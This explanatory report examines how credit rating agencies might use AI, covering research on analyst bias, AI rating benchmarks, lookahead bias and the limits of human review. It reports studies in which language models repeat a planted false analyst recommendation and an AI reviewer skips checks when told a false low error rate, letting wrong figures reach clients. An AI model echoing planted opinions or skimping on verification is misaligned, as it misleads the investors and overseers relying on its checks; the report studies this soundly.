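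When a company crossed its threshold, S&P downgraded it or lowered its outlook within twelve months in about 32% of cases, against 18% for companies in general. Some of the other two-thirds or so may have had a credible plan to reduce their debt, and others may have been valued clients. These figures can't be used to tell whether S&P was being patient or lenient, and the same problem arises whenever someone uses discretion without recording a reason.

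### The same company, another analyst

Agencies often disagree about the same company, and some of the disagreement depends on which analysts cover it. Fracassi, Petry and Tate (2016), in *Does rating analyst subjectivity affect corporate debt pricing?*, linked 44,829 rating announcements on 1,721 US companies between 2000 and 2011 to the analysts named in the reports. They compared analysts rating the same company in the same quarter, so differences between companies could not explain the results, and they also allowed for differences between agencies.

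Individual analysts accounted for 27% to 30% of the variation in ratings between agencies covering the same company, about ten times as much as the agencies themselves did. These percentages are shares of the disagreement between agencies, not of the rating itself. The agencies agreed in about half the quarters in which more than one of them rated a company, and when they disagreed the average difference was 1.28 notches. Some analysts were consistently more optimistic than their peers across all the companies they covered. Private information is unlikely to explain this, since it should be good news for some of an analyst's companies and bad news for others.

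Investors only partly allowed for these leanings. A notch that came from the analyst's usual optimism or pessimism changed the yield on new bonds by 25 basis points (0.25 percentage points), compared with 29 for a notch from any other source. On a $400 million bond, 25 basis points is $1 million a year in interest. An analyst's optimism also predicted rising spreads over the following quarters, which suggests that investors first mistook the optimism for information and later corrected the price.

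Fracassi and colleagues also found that analysts with an MBA or more years at the agency were more accurate, but that ratings became more optimistic and less accurate the longer an analyst had covered a particular company. Analysts who covered more companies were also more accurate. This is mildly reassuring for agencies that want to use AI to raise workloads, but it is not very strong evidence for doing so, because managers may give more companies to their best analysts.

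Analysts' politics make a smaller difference. In *Partisan Professionals*, Kempf and Tsoutsoura (2021) matched analysts to their party affiliation in voter records and found that those who did not belong to the US president's party adjusted ratings downwards more often. Their working paper (2018, revised 2020) covers 557 analysts and 1,984 companies from 2000 to 2018, and again compares analysts rating the same company in the same quarter. Analysts from outside the president's party lowered ratings by 0.013 notches more per quarter, which adds up to 0.21 notches over a four-year term, or about one extra one-notch downgrade for every five companies.

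The gap between Democratic and Republican analysts widened sharply around the 2016 election and was larger among analysts who voted more often. It disappeared for companies whose business depends little on the economy. The two groups seem to have disagreed about how a president's policies would affect borrowers. The study design doesn't show which group was right, but the gap is a problem either way, because a company's creditworthiness does not depend on how its analyst votes.

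An agency that had one AI model rate every company would remove these differences between analysts. But the model might have its own bias, and there would be no second analyst in the same quarter to compare it with.

### The argument for human judgement

Judgement has a mixed record, then, but many people in the industry think it is necessary all the same. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Defaults are rare, so there is little data from which a model can learn.
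2. Conditions change in ways that past data do not show.
3. Managers share information with analysts in conversation.
4. Someone has to weigh conflicting evidence and defend the result.

Therefore ratings need human judgement.

Rare defaults, changing conditions, conversations with managers and the need to weigh evidence are all reasons to expect people to be more accurate. These reasons would lose their force if a machine rated as well without people, which can in principle be tested. The need to defend a rating is a matter of legitimacy. Even a very accurate machine could fail to give borrowers and investors good reason to accept a rating they can't check for themselves.

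### Thin data and changing conditions

S&P Global (2025) argues on its blog that purely statistical models are unreliable for lending with few defaults, because there are too few failures to learn from and too many qualitative factors. Kraft's draft cites Moody's data in which only 0.78% of investment-grade bonds defaulted within three years. Defaults also tend to involve companies already in obvious trouble, so failures of companies like Halden are much harder to find. Of the 130 companies that were rated at the start of 2024 and defaulted that year, 97 were in the CCC/C category, near the bottom of the scale, according to S&P Global's *2024 Annual Global Corporate Default and Rating Transition Study* (2025).

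Defaults are scarce for analysts too, and an analyst will have seen fewer of them than a database holds, so a person won't necessarily do better than a model. A model can also learn from downgrades, bond prices or past ratings. The DESK described a June 2025 study by academics at four US universities in which machine learning picked up signs of downgrades from investors' holdings. S&P Global's solution is what it calls a shadow-rating model, which imitates rating agencies' methodologies and includes structured expert judgement, though its blog post is partly an advertisement for this approach. A model that learns from ratings depends on people having produced good ones, and it will copy their biases along with their skill. Scarce defaults are therefore a reason to include expert judgement somewhere in the system, but they don't show that people must vote on every rating.

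Changing conditions are a better reason to involve people in individual ratings. Fitch Ratings' *Rating Definitions* (2024) warns that the agency's default studies look backwards and that future performance could be materially different. It also says that ratings contain predictions that "by their nature cannot be verified as facts". When a company gets an unusual owner or a new kind of competitor, an analyst can reason about what will probably happen even if the data contain no similar case. For example, Moody's expected Musk to adopt policies at Twitter that the company's ratios did not yet reflect.

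But people have missed large changes too. Deven Sharma, then president of S&P, told Congress in October 2008 that "virtually no one" had anticipated the collapse in the housing market. Fitch also leaves event risk, such as mergers, fraud and lawsuits, out of most ratings until the event happens, so its analysts do not claim to foresee every shock. Language models weaken the argument further because, unlike purely statistical models, they can read about a new owner and reason about the likely consequences much as an analyst would, without needing data on past cases.

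There is also some evidence that judgement becomes less reliable when conditions are changing. Kempf and Tsoutsoura found that the political gap between analysts was 83% larger when Democrats' and Republicans' views of the economy were one standard deviation further apart. Analysts seem to rely more on their existing beliefs when the future of the economy is most in dispute.

### What managers tell analysts

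Besides learning confidential figures and plans, analysts form a view of the managers themselves in meetings. Bonsall and colleagues write that access to management can reveal ability, integrity and corporate culture, among other things. Research on bank lending supports the idea that such knowledge can help. Filomeni, Bose and colleagues (2024) studied a bank's internal ratings of medium-sized, unlisted European companies and found that when loan officers used their discretion to raise a score, the company was less likely to default. These companies publish much less than the large issuers that agencies mostly rate, so talking to their managers probably adds more than it would for a large issuer.

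Much of what managers share with analysts, such as budgets and meeting transcripts, could go straight to an AI tool. Analysts also base some of their qualitative views on public text. Bozanic, Kraft and Tillet (2023), in *Qualitative Disclosure and Credit Analysts' Soft Rating Adjustments*, used automated text analysis of companies' qualitative disclosures and found that analysts' soft adjustments reflected the credit risk information in those disclosures. The strength of this link varied with analysts' access to management, so public text does not seem to be a full substitute for a meeting. But some of what looks like insight from private meetings could be found by reading the filings closely.

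Access can also make analysts less careful. They became less accurate the longer they covered a company, despite having had more time to get to know its managers. The SEC criticised the analysts who rated Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, for paying too little attention to detail in its public filings and failing to probe opaque disclosures. Companies also choose what to reveal, and Fitch has no right to compel them to disclose more.

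Follow-up questions are harder to automate. Halden's committee changed the result because one member asked whether the buyer had signed anything. An AI tool could list the same question, perhaps more reliably. These studies did not measure whether a finance director would answer a tool as candidly as they would an analyst they have known for years.

### Weighing the evidence and defending the result

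Halden has a good business and too much debt, and somebody has to decide how far the business makes up for the debt. Only analysts used to be able to weigh the two in words and give reasons, but AI can now do it too. *CreditXAI* (2025) describes a system in which separate AI agents study a company's business, finances and governance. One agent combines the business and financial assessments into a rating, and the governance agent then decides whether to adjust it. The system also gives a rationale for the rating.

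The accuracy of such systems needs testing, but their design already weakens the claim that only a person can weigh qualitative evidence. They still rely on earlier human judgements, because the agents start from the company's historical ratings and decide whether new evidence justifies a change. The reasons in an agent's written rationale may also not be the ones that produced the rating. This is true of analysts too, who can write a committee paper to justify a conclusion they had already reached.

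Defending a rating means answering questions that its written explanation did not anticipate, and changing the rating if the answers are bad. Under Fitch's procedures, this happens in the rating committee, which normally has five to nine voting members and decides by consensus. A member who cannot accept the consensus must appeal, and a second committee with at least two new members then meets, typically within two business days. An issuer can also request an appeal, but Fitch grants one only if the issuer provides new and relevant information in time.

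In an opinion column in DT Next, an Indian newspaper, the founder of a consulting firm argues more broadly that independent judgement, accountability and trust will remain scarce as AI makes data and models cheap. On this view, investors pay an agency partly because it stands behind its opinion. But an agency could also stand behind a machine's opinion, as it already stands behind the figures in its scorecards. The agency might be legally responsible for a published rating either way. Outsiders don't currently see individual analysts defend their votes anyway, because Fitch does not record committee members' votes or views unless one of them appeals.

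So accountability may require an agency that bears the consequences of its mistakes, without requiring a person to have made each decision. The remaining argument for involving a person concerns the borrower. Suppose Halden's finance director calls to ask what a signed sale agreement would have done to the rating. An analyst who took part in the decision can say that it might well have made the difference, explain why, and take the agreement back to the committee when it arrives. An analyst who only received the tool's explanation can read it out, or put the question to the tool and pass on the answer. If nobody at the agency can judge whether that answer is right, nobody there can defend the rating to Halden.

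## How well AI performs credit analysis

An analyst who relays a tool's answer about Halden should know how often such answers are right. Researchers have tested whether AI can reproduce an agency's rating, whether it can predict a default or a bond's credit spread, and whether experts find its analysis sound.

A tool can reproduce ratings very well and still be useless for predicting defaults. Griffin and Tang found that, before the financial crisis, an agency gave AAA ratings to CDO tranches that had, on average, the protection of a BBB tranche. A model trained on those ratings would have given AAA to similar tranches, and its accuracy would have looked excellent until the downgrades began. A model that spotted the weak tranches would have scored badly because it disagreed with the agency.

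### Reproducing an agency's rating

In *CreditARF* (2025), Shi, Yang and colleagues trained models to match the ratings that six agencies gave to listed US companies between 2010 and 2016. Each of their 2,307 examples paired a company's financial ratios with its annual report. FinBERT, a 2020 language model that specialises in financial text, turned the report into a list of numbers, which a second model combined with the ratios. Adding the reports raised accuracy from 70–73% to 82–83%. Accuracy is how often a model chose the right one of seven letter grades, with BBB+ and BBB- counted as the same grade.

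These figures are probably too high, for two reasons. First, the paper describes setting aside a quarter of the examples for testing but doesn't mention keeping each company's years together, so a model might have learned from a company's 2012 report and then rated its 2013 accounts. Second, the test almost certainly included artificial companies, which the researchers created by blending similar real ones to even out the seven rating categories. The overall scores reported for two simpler models are possible only if each category made up 13% to 16% of the test set, yet very few real companies are rated AAA. The best model found 99% of the AAA cases but only 57% of the A cases, as one would expect if many of the rare cases were close copies of examples it had already seen.

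*CreditXAI*, a later paper with the same lead researcher, tests the same types of model on 5,403 yearly records of US companies. The table gives their accuracy in both papers.

| Type of model | CreditARF, ratios only | CreditARF, ratios and reports | CreditXAI, ratios only | CreditXAI, ratios and reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image-style network (CNN) | 72.7% | 81.7% | 52.2% | 62.5% |
| Graph network (GNN) | 69.8% | 81.7% | 52.2% | 65.6% |
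| Sequence network (LSTM) | 73.0% | 82.9% | 34.9% | 65.1% |

Annual reports helped every time, but the models with reports scored 16 to 19 points lower on the second dataset. The different mix of companies and categories may explain some of the drop.

*CreditXAI* tests a team of AI agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model from early 2025 that much stronger models have since replaced. The agent that read only financial data matched the rating agency's letter grade 64.7% of the time. Adding a business agent raised this to 71.3%, and adding governance and chief analyst agents raised it to 72.6%, seven points above the best conventional model. Another agent supervises the rest by monitoring their inputs, outputs and exchanges. The researchers did not test whether this supervisor catches mistakes, so the experiment gives no reason to rely on it as a check.

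Most of the system's accuracy came from past ratings. When the researchers withheld the earlier years, the combined business and financial score fell from 71.3% to 31.5%, and the business agent's score fell from 54.1% to 1.3%. Ratings usually change slowly. If an agency rates 100 companies and changes ten of the ratings during the year, a tool that repeats last year's ratings is right 90% of the time but misses every company whose rating changed. The researchers did not compare their agents with this rule, which might well have beaten them.

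Older language models did worse. Drinkall, Pierrehumbert and Zohren (2024), in *Forecasting Credit Ratings*, found that the language models they tested forecast company ratings less well than XGBoost, a standard method that adds together the predictions of many small decision trees. They gave XGBoost financial accounts, economic data, and text converted into numbers. The language models handled text very well but were weaker with figures. Developers have released several generations of models since, so this is weak evidence about what current models can do.

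### Predicting distress and bond spreads

Companies fail so rarely that even a good forecasting model raises many false alarms. *V4FinBench* (2026) covers 1.1 million yearly records of companies in Poland, Hungary, the Czech Republic and Slovakia from 2006 to 2021. It classifies a company as distressed if its last available accounts showed more liabilities than assets, negative EBITDA, and short-term assets worth less than 60% of short-term liabilities. Fewer than four records in a thousand met this definition.

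The researchers measured success by AUC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen distressed company a higher risk score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Random guessing would score 0.5. For predictions of distress one year ahead, XGBoost scored 0.937 and Llama-3-8B, a small language model that Meta released in 2024, scored 0.568. For predictions five years ahead, the scores were 0.811 and 0.553.

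Llama's result doesn't show that language models in general are bad at predicting distress. Llama had to answer yes or no from a list of financial measures, after training on a sample with only about 60 distressed companies. XGBoost trained on the same sample, so the comparison was fair, but it tested a weak model on the kind of data that suits XGBoost best. TabPFN, a model designed for tables, matched or beat XGBoost and similar methods on AUC at every horizon once the researchers gave it a more balanced mix of failed and healthy companies.

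An AUC of 0.937 also makes the model look more useful than it is. XGBoost's F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures caught, was 0.218 one year ahead, so at least one of those shares was 22% or lower. An analyst who relied on the tool for surveillance would investigate many false alarms, miss most of the failures, or both.

The researchers put all of a company's records in either the training set or the test set, but they mixed the years. A model could therefore train on accounts from 2015 and be tested on accounts from 2009, whereas an agency can't use future accounts to rate a company. *DefaultGNN* (2026) used a more realistic test, training a model of the links between buyers and sellers on data from 2018 and testing it on data from 2019 to 2023. The model's performance held up much better than XGBoost's as the gap between training and test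 data grew to five years. This is encouraging for agencies that can get transaction data, though the tool is a specialised default model that can't read accounts or explain a rating.

The DESK reported that market sources found AI-generated ratings more appealing than traditional models, and that academic research supported this view. The research it described is about bond spreads and doesn't involve a language model. *Upgrading Credit Pricing and Risk Assessment through Embeddings* (Gabaix, Koijen and colleagues, 2025) uses data on which US corporate bonds mutual funds and insurers held in each quarter from September 2002 to December 2022. It calculates 64 numbers for each company from these holdings, then finds the combination that best explains companies' spreads.

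For BBB bonds, this combination explained 67% of the variation in spreads, compared with 60% for credit ratings together with distance to default, a measure of how far a company's asset value stands above its debts. When the researchers gave each company 64 random numbers instead, the explanatory power disappeared, so the result does not come just from having many numbers to fit. But bond features and the general level of spreads explained 46% without any information about the company's risk. For quarterly changes in spreads, the holdings did slightly worse than ratings and distance to default, explaining 45% against 47%.

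Explaining spreads is also easier than forecasting defaults. The study used each quarter's holdings to explain spreads in the same quarter, and investors' purchases help set those spreads. The researchers also tested whether holdings could predict which investment-grade companies would fall to speculative grade within a year. Adding holdings to ratings and distance to default raised a measure of fit from 24% to 26%. Adding the current bond spread, which analysts can already see, raised it to 27% instead.

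The holdings alone helped predict defaults within five years, but they were no longer statistically significant once the researchers included the spread. Gabaix and colleagues call this evidence on downgrades and defaults "only suggestive" because 20 years is a short period for events this rare. Chicago Booth's *AI Identifies Early Signs of Ratings Downgrades*, an article from one researcher's university, presents the downgrade result without that caution.

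Even when a model predicts spreads well, it can be unclear what its predictions are based on. *Predicting Credit Spreads and Ratings with Machine Learning* (2025) sorted bonds each month by predicted spread and compared the riskiest fifth with the safest. The predictions did not significantly distinguish companies with rising leverage, one of the first things a credit analyst would look for. The researchers took this as a sign that the models had found relationships more complex than any single ratio, but the models could also have missed something important.

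### Analysis that experts find sound

The marking criteria in *FinAutoRubric* (2026), which experts helped to shape, give a good idea of what sound credit analysis involves. The analysis must cover the right borrower and use figures from the right period, currency and set of accounts. It must name its sources and label estimates as estimates, and its conclusion must follow from the evidence. An analysis could meet all these requirements and still be wrong about whether the borrower will repay.

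*Structured Debate Improves Corporate Credit Reasoning in Financial AI* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested AI on non-financial matters such as competition and the stability of management. The study used GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that newer models have long overtaken. In the simpler of its two systems, one agent listed the favourable and adverse signs for a company. In the other, two teams of three agents argued for and against the borrower in ten steps, including cross-examination and rebuttals, and another agent wrote up both sides without picking a winner.

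Five credit professionals scored the reports on three South Korean companies without knowing which system had produced them. The median score for the debate reports was 4 out of 5 for both explanation and practical usefulness, against 3 for the single agent's reports. The debate reports also had a higher median for trustworthiness, but the difference was not statistically significant. The sample is small, and the professionals did not score any reports written by people, so the experiment can't show that either system writes better analysis than an analyst. The researchers also did not check whether the companies later repaid.

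The agents were compared with people only on speed. In a survey, professionals estimated that a case took them about 32 minutes on average, while the single agent took 12 seconds and the debate system took 92 seconds. The agents' times exclude reading and checking the report, which could be substantial work because the agents followed some doubtful instructions. For example, both systems were instructed to treat rising internet searches for a company as favourable, although people also search for companies in trouble.

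Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth*, made a much better comparison of AI with people, though in company valuation rather than credit. They gave 24 AI agents three years of a company's accounts and asked for a complete spreadsheet model with forecasts, a debt schedule and a valuation. Fifty-five people took the same test. On a scale where 60 means meeting the professional standard on every point, senior analysts averaged 88.3, junior analysts 66.0 and finance students 43.2. The best agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 53.4. Developers have released stronger models since the study came out in July 2026, so current agents may score higher.

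The agents were good at building the spreadsheet, but all of them did worse on judgements, such as how fast sales will grow, than on mechanical work, such as making the balance sheet balance. The median gap was 26 points, compared with 3.6 for senior analysts. This fits the way Moody's describes its own use of AI, which leaves the discussion to a committee. The agents also made mechanical errors. One workbook passed 96% of the checks even though its balance sheet did not balance in any of the five forecast years.

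Lu and colleagues also found that professionals disagree a great deal. When the researchers scored one professional's model against another's model of the same company, the median score was 0.33 out of 1. An agent that disagrees with an analyst is therefore not necessarily wrong, so the researchers gave credit for assumptions within the range that professionals use. This is a sensible way to mark judgement, but an agent can score well by resembling professionals without being right about the company's future.

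*FrontierFinance* (2026) tests AI on 25 tasks, including lender models, which project whether a company can meet its debts. Finance professionals completed ten of the tasks for comparison, without the plug-ins and automation tools they would normally use. This makes the conditions more equal for people and AI, but the results probably understate what an analyst can do at work.

### Missing and invented facts

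Halden's missing pension deficit was an extraction failure, and recent tests look for this kind of mistake more directly. *Capital Markets LLM Reliability Score (CM-LRS)* (2026) tests how well models extract debt terms from 15 real bond prospectuses and three invented term sheets. These terms include the coupon, the maturity and any covenants, which are promises such as a limit on further borrowing. The figures must match the document, and any covenant the model lists must really be there. The invented term sheets are useful because no model can have read them in training. But 18 documents are too few to measure rare mistakes. A tool that invented a covenant in one of every 50 documents would probably not do so in any of the 18.

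*FormaFin* (2026) is a larger test of whether AI can apply covenants, built from 12,517 clauses on financial ratios in credit agreements filed with the SEC. Companies reuse their own wording, and if the clauses had been split by agreement, 64% of the test clauses would have come from borrowers that the model had already seen in training. The paper therefore tests only on new borrowers and excludes clauses that closely resemble the training examples. It also varies the companies' figures, placing some only 1% above or below the limit, where a small error changes the answer.

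To get an answer key, the researchers had two models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Qwen3.8-27B, interpret each test clause separately, and kept only the 143 clauses on which the two interpretations agreed exactly. This method produces reliable answers with little effort, but it removes the clauses that at least one model misinterpreted. A high score on the remaining clauses would therefore overstate how well a tool handles ordinary loan agreements, and the discarded clauses are probably the ones that most need an analyst.

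Software can block some invented figures. *Better Deck or Different Judge?* (2026) describes an AI system that built documents including annual credit reviews and advice on ratings. Each number in the text had to come from a register that listed its source and formula. The system would accept a debt ratio of 2.99 from the register but reject a sentence in which the model typed "about 3.0" itself. It also rejected a title that described a fall when the registered ratio had risen. These checks make it hard for a model to make up a number, but they don't show whether the register is complete. If someone had registered Halden's debt as $600 million without the pension deficit, the ratio of 3.0 would have passed every check.

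### Copying a human's opinion

If an agency asked a language model for a second opinion on Halden and gave it the whole file, including the analyst's recommendation of BBB-, the model's agreement would be weaker evidence than it seems. *Fin-Bias* (Hu and Zhao, 2026) tested a similar situation with 8,868 reports by stock analysts, who recommend shares as bullish, neutral or bearish rather than assign credit ratings. It asked about 18 models for their own recommendation after showing them the report as published, without its opening recommendation, or with a false recommendation in its place.

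GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, agreed with the analyst 87% of the time when the recommendation was left out and 95% of the time when it was included. When the researchers planted a false recommendation, GPT-5 repeated it in 33.5% of cases. Because GPT-5 disagreed with analysts only 13% of the time when it saw no recommendation, the false one must have changed its answer in about a fifth of the reports. The other models repeated the false recommendation between 11% and 60% of the time, and larger models did not reliably repeat it less often. Newer models may behave differently.

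Hu and Zhao compared the recommendations of analysts and AI models with later stock returns. The analysts were right about 33% of the time, as were nearly all the models that could see the analyst's recommendation. Without it, several small open models, which anyone can download, fell to about 27%, while GPT-5 did about as well as before. Always answering "neutral" would have beaten them all, because 40% of the stocks turned out to be neutral on the researchers' definition. When the researchers removed sentences that expressed strong opinions as well as the recommendation, accuracy rose by half a point for GPT-5 and two to four points for most of the open models, but it still didn't reach 40%.

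An agency that wants an independent check should remove the analyst's recommendation, and preferably the analyst's arguments, before giving a model the file. However, those arguments may include facts that appear nowhere else. Past ratings pose the same problem, and the agents in *CreditXAI* depended on them. People also copy AI output, which is a separate problem for human review.

### When the model already knows what happened

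Suppose Halden had defaulted in 2023, and a researcher gave a language model its 2021 accounts and asked how likely a default was. If the model's training text included news of the default, a correct answer might come from memory rather than analysis. The researcher can avoid this with an ordinary statistical model by training it only on earlier years. But a language model's training text usually already covers the later years, so splitting the test data by date is not enough.

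*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) gives the example of a July 2020 headline about Kodak's shares tripling after news of a loan to make drug ingredients. Training text often contains both the original news and later articles on how the market reacted, so a model can learn the event and its outcome together. Company failures also attract a lot of coverage, so credit tests are vulnerable to the same problem.

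*DatedGPT* (2026) measured the size of the effect on stock forecasts by comparing models trained on text up to the year before each headline with versions that had read text from later years. The later text raised a portfolio's return from 28.3 to 33.0 basis points for the DatedGPT models, and from 5.9 to 9.7 for a version of another model. ChronoGPT, a third family of models, did not show the pattern, but its forecasts were weak in general. The advantage would disappear in real use, because a model can't have read text from after the date of its forecast.

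Most historical tests of language models on well-known companies may be flawed because the models could have learned the outcomes in training. The agents in *CreditXAI* rated US companies whose past ratings are public, so Gemini may have seen some of those ratings in training. But the agents' accuracy was only 31.5% without the past ratings, which suggests that Gemini was not recalling many of them. Lu and colleagues cut off their agents' internet access and penalised any workbook that used information from after the test date. These are good precautions, but they do not remove what a model learned in training.

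The most reliable solution is to test a model on events that happened after its training ended. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) used 3,000 questions from prediction markets, where people bet on future events. About half were settled by the end of 2024 and the rest from 30 June 2025 onwards. The paper left out questions settled in the six months between, because a model may know a little about events after its official cutoff date.

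Training cutoff dates are less certain than they look. *LLMLagBench* (2025) lists the dates developers report, models' own answers when asked, and estimates from tests of the models' knowledge. For xAI's Grok-3, the developer reported November 2024 but the estimate was December. For Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic reported January 2025 but the model's answer was April 2024. A researcher who relied on that answer would have treated nine months of events as new to the model, though its training data may have covered them.

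Testing a model's credit ratings against new events is difficult because defaults are rare. Only 33 of the companies that S&P counted as defaulting in 2024 had started the year rated above the CCC/C category. A researcher who waited a year would have few cases that weren't already fairly obvious, and by then developers would probably have replaced the model. Downgrades are more common, so testing on them is quicker. But a model that predicts downgrades is partly predicting what the rating agencies will do, and it could do that well while making the same mistakes as the agencies about who will repay.

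## When human review catches errors

Even a tool that does well in tests will misread some borrowers' accounts, and agencies rely on people to notice. Whether people notice depends largely on their working conditions. Oversight is effective only when the reviewer has the source evidence, the time to read it, the skill to understand it, the authority to reject the tool's result, and a reason to use that authority. In Halden's case, the source evidence is the audited accounts, not just the figures that a tool copied from them. An expert with the full accounts but only ten minutes will probably never reach the pension note. An analyst with a whole week may find the note but keep quiet about it if the last person who held up a rating got a bad appraisal.

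Approval before publication is the only review that can keep a wrong rating from investors. Later monitoring can limit the damage, but if the agency corrects Halden's rating from BBB- to BB+ three months after the bond sale, funds limited to investment-grade debt will already own the bond. Monitoring does have the advantage of new evidence, such as another year's accounts, a fall in the bond's price or a lower rating from a competitor.

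In a rating agency's files, a signature given without any checking looks the same as one given after a review. One way to tell them apart is to ask what would have made the signer refuse. If nothing in the papers could have, the signature puts a name on the rating without adding a check. The number of refusals is a less reliable guide, because a manager who approves 1,000 drafts in a row may be careless or may have a very good AI tool.

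### Who would notice Halden's missing debt

Suppose an AI tool reads Halden's accounts and misses the $200 million pension deficit and a $100 million bank loan due within a year, which the balance sheet lists among short-term liabilities. The tool reports debt of $500 million, so leverage comes out at 2.5 times EBITDA instead of 4.0. If a ratio of 2.5 scores 10 and a ratio of 4.0 scores 13, the weighted total falls from 11.0 to 10.1, and the scorecard indicates BBB- instead of BB+.

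The lead analyst has the best chance of noticing, because the analyst has the accounts. If Halden pays $42 million a year in interest, that is 7% of $600 million, which is a believable rate, but 8.4% of $500 million, which looks high for a company on the edge of investment grade. An analyst who does this division will look for more debt and find the bank loan. But with the loan included, leverage is 3.0 and the indication is still BBB-. The analyst can't detect the pension deficit from the interest bill and has to read the notes to find it, but may think that finding the loan has already solved the problem.

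The committee is less likely to notice the error. When the scorecard indicated BB+, the analyst had to defend an override, and the committee rejected it after a member asked about the unsigned valve sale. Now the scorecard indicates BBB-, the same rating the analyst reaches, so there is no override to defend and the question may never come up. The analyst might even use the valve sale to argue for BBB. The committee could then ask about the sale, reject BBB and settle on BBB-, which would still be wrong even though the committee had reviewed the rating as well as before.

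Halden's finance staff know what the company owes and check the draft for factual errors, but this mistake gives Halden an investment-grade rating, so they have a reason not to report it. Some finance directors would report it anyway, if only because a later correction would be embarrassing, but an agency shouldn't count on that. The review function tests the methodology, which is sound, and would find the mistake only if it happened to check Halden's file against the accounts. Next year's surveillance might also miss it, because the same tool could misread the new accounts in the same way, and the figures for the two years would then be consistent. An outsider might notice first, such as another agency that rates Halden BB+ or an investor with a separate spreadsheet.

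### How many errors reviewers have to catch

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 credit reviews, analysts working without AI get 30 wrong (3%), while AI drafts are wrong in 50 (5%). Reviewers must catch 20 of those 50 errors, or 40%, for the drafts to end up as accurate as the analysts' own work. If they catch fewer, the agency produces ratings faster but less accurately than it would without AI.

Reviewers probably need to catch more than 40% of the tool's mistakes to break even, because they also spoil some good drafts. If they wrongly change 1% of the 950 correct ones, they add nine or ten errors and have to catch about 59% of the tool's mistakes. The calculation also treats every error as equally bad. The analysts' errors would be scattered across companies, whereas a tool that cannot read one way of presenting pensions could get a whole industry wrong in the same quarter.

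A second reviewer adds little by checking the same draft as the first. Suppose that 25 of the 50 errors leave a trace in the draft, such as totals that don't add up, while the other 25 are visible only in the accounts. A careful reader of the draft catches 80% of the errors that leave a trace, or 20, which is just enough to break even. An equally careful second reader of the draft catches four of the remaining five. A second reviewer who works from the accounts instead, and catches 40% of the 30 errors the first reader missed, finds 12.

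| Arrangement | Errors left in 1,000 reviews |
|---|---|
| Analyst without AI | 30 |
| AI draft, no review | 50 |
| AI draft, one reader of the draft | 30 |
| AI draft, two readers of the same draft | 26 |
| AI draft, one reader of the draft and one of the accounts | 18 |

If five committee members read only the draft, the last three would find about one more error between them. A committee is therefore a poor way to catch extraction errors, though the extra members are still useful at Halden because they also argue about prospects and policy.

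Juniors could train by entering the accounts by hand before seeing the tool's version, which is also the most thorough check on the tool. If the analyst's errors and the tool's were unrelated, both would be wrong in only one or two cases in 1,000. Exactly one would be wrong in about 77, and somebody would have to look into those. In practice an obscure note can lead both to make an error, so more errors would get through. Because double entry is slow, an agency could reserve it for companies near the BBB- line, such as Halden, which is close to the line whether its total is 10.1 or 11.0.

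How carefully reviewers check depends on how reliable they think the tool is. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) includes a proof that a reviewer who overrates the drafter will check less and let more errors through, whatever the relationship between time spent checking and errors found. Its experiment used an AI model as the reviewer and planted errors in the drafts. In one test, 30% of the drafts were faulty. When the instructions gave the true error rate, the reviewer looked something up in all 40 reviews. When they gave a rate of 3%, it looked nothing up in 29 of the 40, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of the briefs instead of none. The false rate saved 21 minutes of checking per draft, but the instructions counted each escaped error as a loss of 600 minutes, so the average loss was 135 minutes per draft.

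*Counting the Bandages* tested one AI reviewer with the costs written into its instructions, and people may behave differently. Still, an agency could easily create the same situation by telling analysts that a tool is 97% accurate when that figure comes from tidy test documents. Accurate tools create another problem, because people tend to miss a larger share of what they are searching for when it is rare. The paper has no evidence on this effect because almost none of its drafts contained errors when the error rate was low.

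### Why reviewers accept wrong results

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), a study of AI-assisted scientific writing, makes the usual distinction between errors of commission, in which a person accepts something false from the machine, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to notice a problem the machine missed. Missing Halden's debt was an error of omission. If the tool had invented a $300 million loan, the analyst would have looked for it in the accounts and not found it, but the analyst had nothing to look up when the tool left a loan out.

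People are less likely to stay alert to an AI tool's errors when it is usually right than when it is wrong half the time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) examined usually reliable tools in two studies of people making judgements with an AI's output in front of them. It concluded that giving these people meaningful help is not a trivial problem.

Managers can make some difference by encouraging staff to question the AI. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu, an information systems researcher at Arizona State University, in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when they were encouraged to evaluate AI recommendations critically. This is Lu's own account in a university publication, but it is relevant to rating agencies because whether analysts have a reason to disagree is probably the condition agencies can change most easily.

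### Lenders who could overrule a model

The best evidence on people working with scores comes from lending, and much of it predates language models. *Machine plus man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2020) studied suppliers that let business customers pay for goods later. These lenders subscribed to a platform whose model predicted late payment and recommended a credit limit for each customer. The 2019 working paper, *Machine + Man*, covers 428 lenders and nearly 500,000 borrowers. The researchers gave a random half of the lenders a slider to raise or lower the recommended limit, and told them to use their expertise and private information. The other half saw only the recommendation, though they could still lend more or less than it suggested.

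Lenders with the slider moved credit between customers without lending more in total. Their increases were much larger than their cuts. Over the next two months, their payment defaults fell by 13% more than those of the other lenders. "Default" here meant only that a bill had become up to 30 days overdue, which is much milder than a D rating.

The improvement came almost entirely from private companies with no social media accounts, about which the model presumably had little information. For public companies, and for private companies that used social media, the model did as well without the extra discretion. Where many lenders competed for a customer, the lenders with the slider ended up with worse credit risk. Their total orders rose sharply, so they may have knowingly accepted the risk to win sales. Rating agencies did something similar when they enlarged the AAA tranches of CDOs to match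 a more lenient rival.

Costello and colleagues followed the loans for only two months and did not preregister their comparisons between types of borrower, although they based them on existing theory. Costello also sat on the platform's advisory board. Their result, like Filomeni and colleagues' study of unlisted companies, suggests that discretion matters least for the large issuers that agencies mostly rate. Halden, a newcomer to the bond market, is more like the companies for which lenders' knowledge helped.

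Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied a company that lends to small businesses, where loan officers decide on applications after seeing an AI recommendation. They found that the officers added more profit when decisions used more soft information, meaning knowledge that is hard to put into numbers, and less when the officers' own interests conflicted with the lender's.

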